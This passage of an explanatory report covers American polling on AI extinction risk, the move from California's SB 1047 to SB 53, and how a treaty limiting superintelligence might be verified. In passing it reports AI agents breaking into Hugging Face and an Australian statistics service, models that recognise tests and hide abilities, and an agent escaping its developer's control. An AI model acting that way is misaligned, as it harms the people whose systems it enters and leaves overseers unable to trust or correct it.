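However, the participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for three years. They came from an online panel balanced for ideology and gender, and they answered two years before the break-in at Hugging Face made loss of control a news story. They could also rate two dangers equally high, whereas a regulator has to divide a fixed budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens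 to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. No other team seems to have repeated the experiments.

California offers some evidence that a legislature can deal with both catastrophic AI harms and more immediate ones. In September 2024, while the state argued over SB 1047, its bill on catastrophic harms, Governor Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. Two weeks after signing SB 53 in 2025, he signed a law on companion chatbots. Nobody knows, though, what else the legislature would have passed without SB 1047.

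### What Americans tell pollsters

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents.

Many people who worry about human survival do not want AI development to stop. In the same poll, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

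People are about equally concerned about human control of AI and about jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development.

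Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. But only 21% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. When the alternative was no regulation, the ban won 63% to 17%.

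The 82% and the 21% come from the same 1,007 people, surveyed over two days. The ban covered more systems than the first statement did, which explains some of the gap. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, especially when nobody mentions a drawback or an alternative. The same caution applies to a Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported in September. It found 68% in favour of the Sanders and Casar proposal for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, including 63% of Republicans, but it did not offer mandatory standards as an alternative.

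Several poll sponsors have a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* that it works to educate the public about the need for oversight to reduce "catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). That survey described "superhuman AI" to respondents before asking about it. The description mentioned benefits as well as risks, but also said that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks.

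The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) highlights the 64% of adults who opposed building superhuman AI until it is proven safe. That figure includes the 30% who said nobody should ever build it, so only about a third of adults would accept it once it is proven safe.

The same survey comes close to comparing "extinction" with other words. It asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. For human extinction, 66% said yes, the same share as for systems becoming impossible to control, and 65% said yes for concentrated power. If people had taken the questions literally, extinction should have come far ahead, because it is much worse than the others. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason, probably because they did not believe it would happen or had misread the scale.

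| Pollster | Date and sample | What people responded to | Danger named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether this is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | Extinction | 66% good, 23% bad |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control | Loss of control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
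| AI Policy Institute | The same | Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | Bioweapons and loss of control | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | A pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Not reported | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, adults | Concern about future AI systems | Threat to human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
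| AP-NORC | September 2026, adults | Whether the government should keep AI under human control | Loss of control | About 80% extremely or very important |

In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette also asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% were opposed and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI.

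Milder wording can get more agreement. Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought "AI safety and security" should be subject to rules, though they disagreed about who should write them. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which mentions extinction. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and many named climate change.

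Gallup asked about having any rules at all, whereas the 2023 statement called for making AI risk a *global priority*, so they differ in more than how they describe the risk. To isolate the effect of the description, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample about the same law, telling one half that it would prevent extinction and the other that it would prevent catastrophe. None of these polls reports such a test.

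### Which messages move people to act?

Campaigners need people to act as well as agree, and talk of extinction seems to be a poor way to move them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, and that few can relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives.

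In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The group also found that extinction mobilised people less than any other harm it tested, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand safeguards against catastrophic AI, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about catastrophe would fail.

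A longer argument can still change minds. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment under unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and the survey measured beliefs, not actions.

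People may support ordinary safety rules without believing that AI could cause extinction. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reaction to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most persuasive story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and then to future catastrophes. People's support for six policies did not depend on how much they worried about catastrophic AI risk.

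That helps the case for independent testing more than the case for a ban on superintelligence, because a voter who supports rules to protect jobs may see no reason to stop a model that poses no threat to jobs until it escapes.

### What would the companies gain?

To assess the charge of regulatory capture, one has to say which rule would help which company. Extinction warnings could help to justify at least four such rules:

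- **Licences for powerful models** would favour established developers. If a licence cost $20 million a year to maintain, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and a rival with $40 million would spend half.
- **Limits on releasing models openly** would help companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by removing free alternatives.
- **A mild national law that overrides state laws** would help every large developer by blocking stricter rules.
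- **A duty to publish safety plans** would favour companies that already publish them, because their competitors would have to bear the same cost.

The response to SB 1047 is some evidence against the claim that the largest AI developers want strict rules that only they can afford. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill and, after they did, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

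The companies' later lobbying fits the third rule better. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Amodei opposed publicly and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

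Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 fits the fourth rule. The law required large rivals to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic had done since 2023. This requirement would have served Anthropic's interest even if its executives were entirely sincere, and that does not make it a bad requirement.

The record counts against the idea that companies talk about extinction to obtain strict licensing. It does not rule out the charge that the warnings make executives look responsible while their lobbyists resist binding law. OpenAI's call in September 2026 for mandatory national rules could be a real change, but how far it can be relied on depends on what the company does when legislators write a specific bill. Public records also miss much private lobbying.

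Some people who warn of extinction have little to gain from doing so. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of all harms, which would be odd if the company wanted to spread fear of extinction.

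### When AI becomes a security threat

In the 1990s the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority attempts it by declaring that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, and the attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees. A government can then do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or suspending normal rights.

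A government's response to warnings about AI depends heavily on whose survival it believes is at stake. A president who believes that superintelligence threatens humanity has a reason to stop every developer, including those at home, but one who believes that a rival's superintelligence threatens the nation has a reason to build one faster. Campaigners who call AI an existential threat cannot control which conclusion a government draws.

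Research suggests that presenting AI as a national security matter is a powerful way to win support. In a 2021 study of China, Jinghan Zeng found that the central government did this partly to mobilise local governments, companies and the public behind AI development. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an analysis of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which portrayed AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also argue that people who warn of existential risk tend to favour centralised control by experts, at the expense of democratic debate. Their own comparison of three texts shows what some advocates want, but not how it has affected government policy.

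Britain is a better example of an institution shifting its attention. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. As critics had predicted, grave risks pushed bias aside. But the government justified the change mainly on national security grounds and did not mention human extinction.

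Warnings of extinction had not led to exceptional measures by December 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill, with prison terms of up to 20 years, would be such a measure, but Congress had not passed it. American controls on chip exports to China restrict trade severely, but presidents have justified them on grounds of national security.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators dealt with the most serious AI risks through ordinary law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction nine months earlier. Hinton and Bengio both supported the bill. Its text referred to "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or cyberattack, and did not mention extinction.

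In August 2024, before the legislature voted, Wiener narrowed his bill. He dropped a proposed state agency, removed criminal penalties for lying to regulators, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had distinguished AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones and said he could not solve everything. In his veto message, he objected instead that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous.

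After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report did not dismiss hypothetical risks, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. But it recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation rather than a ban on dangerous releases. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

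| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the harm | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed |
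| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

If a model cost $500 million in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused serious harm and up to $150 million for a later one.

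SB 53 clearly requires less of companies than SB 1047 did. Its language is also narrower in places. For example, it dropped a clause that covered other grave harms of comparable severity. But "catastrophic risk", the term in SB 53, sounds worse than SB 1047's "critical harm", and only SB 53 explicitly mentions a model that evades its developer's control. Legislators used graver words for weaker requirements, much as governments have been most willing to sign texts about "existential" risks when those texts are not binding.

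One case cannot show why the language and the remedy both changed. Legislators may have changed the language to suit a weaker remedy, or the remedy may have been weakened because warnings of disaster failed to persuade the governor. Company lobbying or the threat that Congress would override state laws could also explain both changes. The similar narrowing of New York's RAISE Act is hardly independent evidence, because New York's governor wanted to match California.

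The EU's AI Act suggests that a law can give regulators strong powers without using alarming language. It refers only to "systemic risk", yet it lets regulators order a general-purpose model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue. To find out whether language affects remedies, researchers would have to compare many AI bills, including those that failed, and check whether the language or the remedies changed first.

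## Could a superintelligence agreement be defined, verified and enforced?

Governments could agree on a limit to AI training now and check much of the compliance by counting chips. They would have to revise the limit often, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Enforcement is the weakest part of such an agreement. The United States and China, where companies do most frontier development, have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but not to any limits on AI.

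### What could trigger a rule?

A treaty needs a trigger that people can observe before extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the rule afterward. The main candidates are the computation used in training, a model's measured abilities, the automation of AI research, and reports of incidents.

Computation is the easiest measure to know in advance. Developers have to reserve the chips, so they can estimate how many operations (FLOP) a training run will take before it starts. The EU sets its compute threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and California at 10<sup>26</sup>. But computation doesn't measure what a model can do. A company can improve performance without a large new training run by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a finished model reason for longer.

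Tests of a model's abilities measure the danger more directly, but a dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone runs them. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that governments must halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, a treaty has to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Tests can also understate the danger if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual.

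A rule against automated AI research would cover recursive self-improvement, the process that many people fear most. Inspectors would struggle to detect it from outside, since satellite images of a data centre do not show whether a person or an AI chose the experiments. They would need the company's records and an agreed measure of automation, such as the share of experiments that no person had approved.

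Incident reports describe things that have happened, so governments that disagree about superintelligence can still agree that an agent broke into a database. But someone has to notice and report the incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) dates the OpenAI intrusion into Australia's health statistics service to June, about three months before the prime minister disclosed it. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached the records of individual patients.

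| Trigger | When governments could know | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Better methods, and small models that learn from large ones |
| Measured abilities | During or after training | Abilities that the tests do not cover or that a model hides |
| Automated AI research | While the research is going on | Work that a company wrongly records as directed by people |
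| Incident reports | After the event | Anything nobody noticed or reported |

A treaty could use these triggers together. The amount of computation a project uses could determine whether inspectors visit it, and test results could determine what its developer may do next. A serious incident could lead inspectors to reconsider an earlier decision. The Call for Control mentions only "capability thresholds" and does not explain how to measure them.

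### How quickly would a compute threshold go out of date?

The draft treaty cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues, from 2024, that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Assume that this continues. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>

operations in three years. A treaty that banned training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would forbid the model now and permit an equally capable one a little over two years later.

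The result depends heavily on the rate, as the table shows for the same model.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Needed after three years | Time until a 10<sup>25</sup> limit permits the model |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 year |

The threefold figure comes from a period when people did nearly all AI research, so the rate may be higher now. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A threshold lowered on a fixed schedule would not have fallen fast enough to match it.

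Governments could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, but they would then have to inspect smaller and smaller sites. Suppose one H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days takes about 11,600 of these chips. If the computation needed for an equally capable model fell by two-thirds every year, a run of the same length would take about 430 chips after three years and 16 after six. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, which many small companies could afford.

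### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

OpenAI and others have named the IAEA as a model for an AI authority. In countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, its system of safeguards works in four steps:

1. **Declaration.** The government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the designs of its nuclear plants.
2. **Accounting.** Each plant records what arrives and what leaves. The opening stock plus arrivals, minus departures, should equal the closing stock.
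3. **Inspection.** Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, review camera footage and wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium or plutonium.
4. **Referral.** If the agency's board finds that a government has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 102 kg, the missing 8 kg is the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounting is less decisive at a very large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

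The first step has a weakness, because a government can leave things out. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

Referral depends on the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five countries as nuclear powers, and they choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which the nuclear system largely exempts from inspection. The IAEA's record is therefore weak evidence of whether great powers would accept inspection of their own most valuable technology.

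### What could AI inspectors count?

Nuclear safeguards work because making a bomb requires a few kilograms of material that is rare, measurable and impossible to copy, and AI has no exact equivalent of that material.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can people copy it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes, by weight | No | Secret plants |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | Only by building a chip factory | The same chip can do permitted and forbidden work |
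| Data centres | Yes, if they are large | No | Their purpose is invisible from outside |
| Model weights | Hardly | Yes, perfectly | One theft can spread the model everywhere |
| Algorithms | No | Yes | A researcher can remember them |

Chips are the closest match, but they can switch from running a model for customers to training a new one on the same day, so inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

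Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. An inspector who arrives after a theft cannot tell how many copies exist. This is another reason to apply the limit before training.

### What has verification research demonstrated?

The simplest verification methods are the most reliable. Analysts can find large data centres using satellite pictures, building permits and electricity use. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold and to whom. In late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in.

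If a government has registered all its chips, inspectors need to check only some of them. Suppose 1% of the chips take part in a forbidden training run and inspectors pick 300 at random. The chance that they pick at least one chip used in the run is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Sampling reveals the violation only if inspectors can recognise forbidden work, and it doesn't cover unregistered chips.

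Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how a model was trained. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and the developer would later hand over the training records. Inspectors could then rerun a short stretch of training from one snapshot and check whether it produced the next. If it did not, the records would probably be false. Shavit and two colleagues later tested related checks on small language models, but it would be much harder to make such checks work against a hostile government with its own chip designers.

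Some Nvidia chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they are running. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could get around such protections with equipment costing under $1,000. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty will have that access to its own servers. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with on-site inspectors and turn to tamper-resistant devices in the chips once engineers have developed them.

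*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, reviews the field and identifies six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Weak methods can be useful together. If three independent methods each caught a violation half the time, the chance that all three missed it would be one in eight. But Baker and colleagues concluded that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack.

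### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's November 2025 draft combines most of these methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful countries. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and both governments could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

The treaty would divide new training runs into three groups:

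- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, they could train freely.

The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that anyone can download, took roughly four and five times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow, though people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because later models will do more with the same amount.

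To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, 16 chips would pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Someone who secretly linked 100 such groups could reach the upper threshold in a week.

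The draft requires finding old chips as well as tracking new ones. Tracking only new chips would be cheaper, and they will soon outnumber the old ones, but a hidden stock of 100,000 chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has one million chips or a hundred million.

The treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. According to the draft, this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Developers of medium-sized models might have to choose from a list of approved methods. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

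Countries outside the coalition would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, coalition members would apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then use any other means they had to disrupt its work. That could include the kind of sabotage that supporters of deterrence recommend.

The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for all this and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

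### Objections to the draft

The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better algorithms would gradually make any limit on computation ineffective. The worked example above supports them. Without limits on research, a 16-chip cluster six years from now could do what takes more than 11,000 chips today.

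It is more doubtful whether governments could verify the ban. To detect violations, the draft relies on the small number of expert researchers, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Interviewing a scientist may reveal little about the experiments thousands of AI agents ran overnight. Inspectors would have to monitor how companies use existing models, while the draft focuses on training.

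The draft anticipates part of this problem, saying that if someone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governance must control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. If that is right, the treaty may already need these more invasive measures, which its drafters hoped to avoid.

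Another objection is that a government could openly leave the treaty and use its chips before anyone could stop it. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than 12 days at the speed assumed above. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, by comparison, aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Nobody knows whether 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be enough for superintelligence, and 10<sup>28</sup> operations would take the same site more than three years.

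Destroying the chips and their factories would lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, according to the draft. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. They rely instead on strong verification and on governments willing to act. With less warning, those governments would have to agree more completely on their response in advance.

Some critics will also fear a system that tracks chips and watches researchers. The draft's answer is that superintelligence itself might leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This is a strong answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting the surveillance for little in return.

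A partial treaty would delay superintelligence for less time than a global one. The draft estimates that an American pause would give the world about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. This is why it puts the United States and China first but still asks for worldwide enforcement.

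### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started with something much smaller than a superintelligence agreement. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

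The channel could help if China mistook an American company's escaped agent for a deliberate attack. The United States could explain that nobody had ordered the agent's actions, but this would help only if China believed it. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in EconoTimes, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

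Neither government had filled these gaps by mid-November. When Axios reported on the summit in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did describe wider aims. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments would also use the dialogue to share testing methods. That could matter more than the hotline in the long run, because governments that use the same tests have a basis for agreeing on a capability threshold.

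The United States and China both have reasons to stay silent after an AI incident. An alert may reveal how capable a secret model is, or where a country's computers are vulnerable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes talks that went ahead amid American accusations of AI theft. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

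Setting a threshold for incidents requires both people who understand the models and people who can commit a government. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

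Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

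China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that agreement. It quotes Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. A rule about military decisions would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no army took part in it.

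In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Such controls give Washington practice in tracking hardware, which a treaty would require, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy because they were trying to develop a domestic supply, though he thought they were many years behind. If they catch up, the records of a few foreign suppliers will no longer be enough, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

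### China's position and the Call for Control

Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a stronger voice, Xinhua reports. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated in Shanghai and describes as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

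Fu did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. His position also does not fit MIRI's plan very well, because he criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and the plan's Executive Council would have only two members. A UN body would give more countries a say, but many more of them would have to agree before it could change a threshold. AI methods are improving severalfold a year, so that delay could make the threshold useless.

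The institution suggested in the Call for Control would have to start without several leading AI powers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain may still play a part, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

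Such an institution could do some useful work even without the two leading powers. Its members could require independent tests of any model sold in their markets. They could inspect data centres on their own territory, including those that foreign companies build in the United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call. They could also share incident reports, so that the next government to suffer an intrusion might learn of it sooner.

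The signatories' one source of real leverage is the supply of chip-making machines. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the German company Zeiss makes their optics. The two governments could in principle allow sales only to factories that record where their chips go. But ASML also depends on American parts, and the Dutch government has limited exports to China partly under American pressure. It would find it much harder to impose the same restrictions on American companies.

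The institution could not inspect a training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and it might not learn that a model had crossed a threshold unless the developer or a whistleblower disclosed it. It could still prepare methods and train inspectors for a later agreement. The IAEA opened in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and gave it most of its inspection work. But the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from the start.

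### Lessons from the Baruch Plan and the INF Treaty

An early attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control failed because countries disagreed about who should give something up first. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would dispose of them after the controls were in place.

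The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

An AI treaty would have the same problem as Baruch's plan if China had to open its data centres while American companies kept training. Each step would have to require concessions from both countries at the same time. MIRI's draft does this better than Baruch's plan did, since both countries would stop large training runs together. But the United States would give up a lead that Trump has promised to keep.

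The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was more successful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Because the treaty banned the whole class instead of limiting its size, inspectors could establish a violation by finding a single missile.

Inspectors still had to tell forbidden missiles from permitted ones. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia made a legal long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one. American inspectors were stationed at its gates for 13 years. They could check large vehicles and X-ray some missiles as they left, but they did not enter the production lines. Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a factory in Utah. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned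 missile.

The lesson for AI is to choose rules that a single observation can show someone has broken. MIRI's limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites is one such rule, because an inspector who finds a seventeenth chip doesn't need to know what it was computing. The draft's ban on research towards superintelligence doesn't meet this standard, because two honest inspectors could read the same paper and disagree about whether it leads towards superintelligence.
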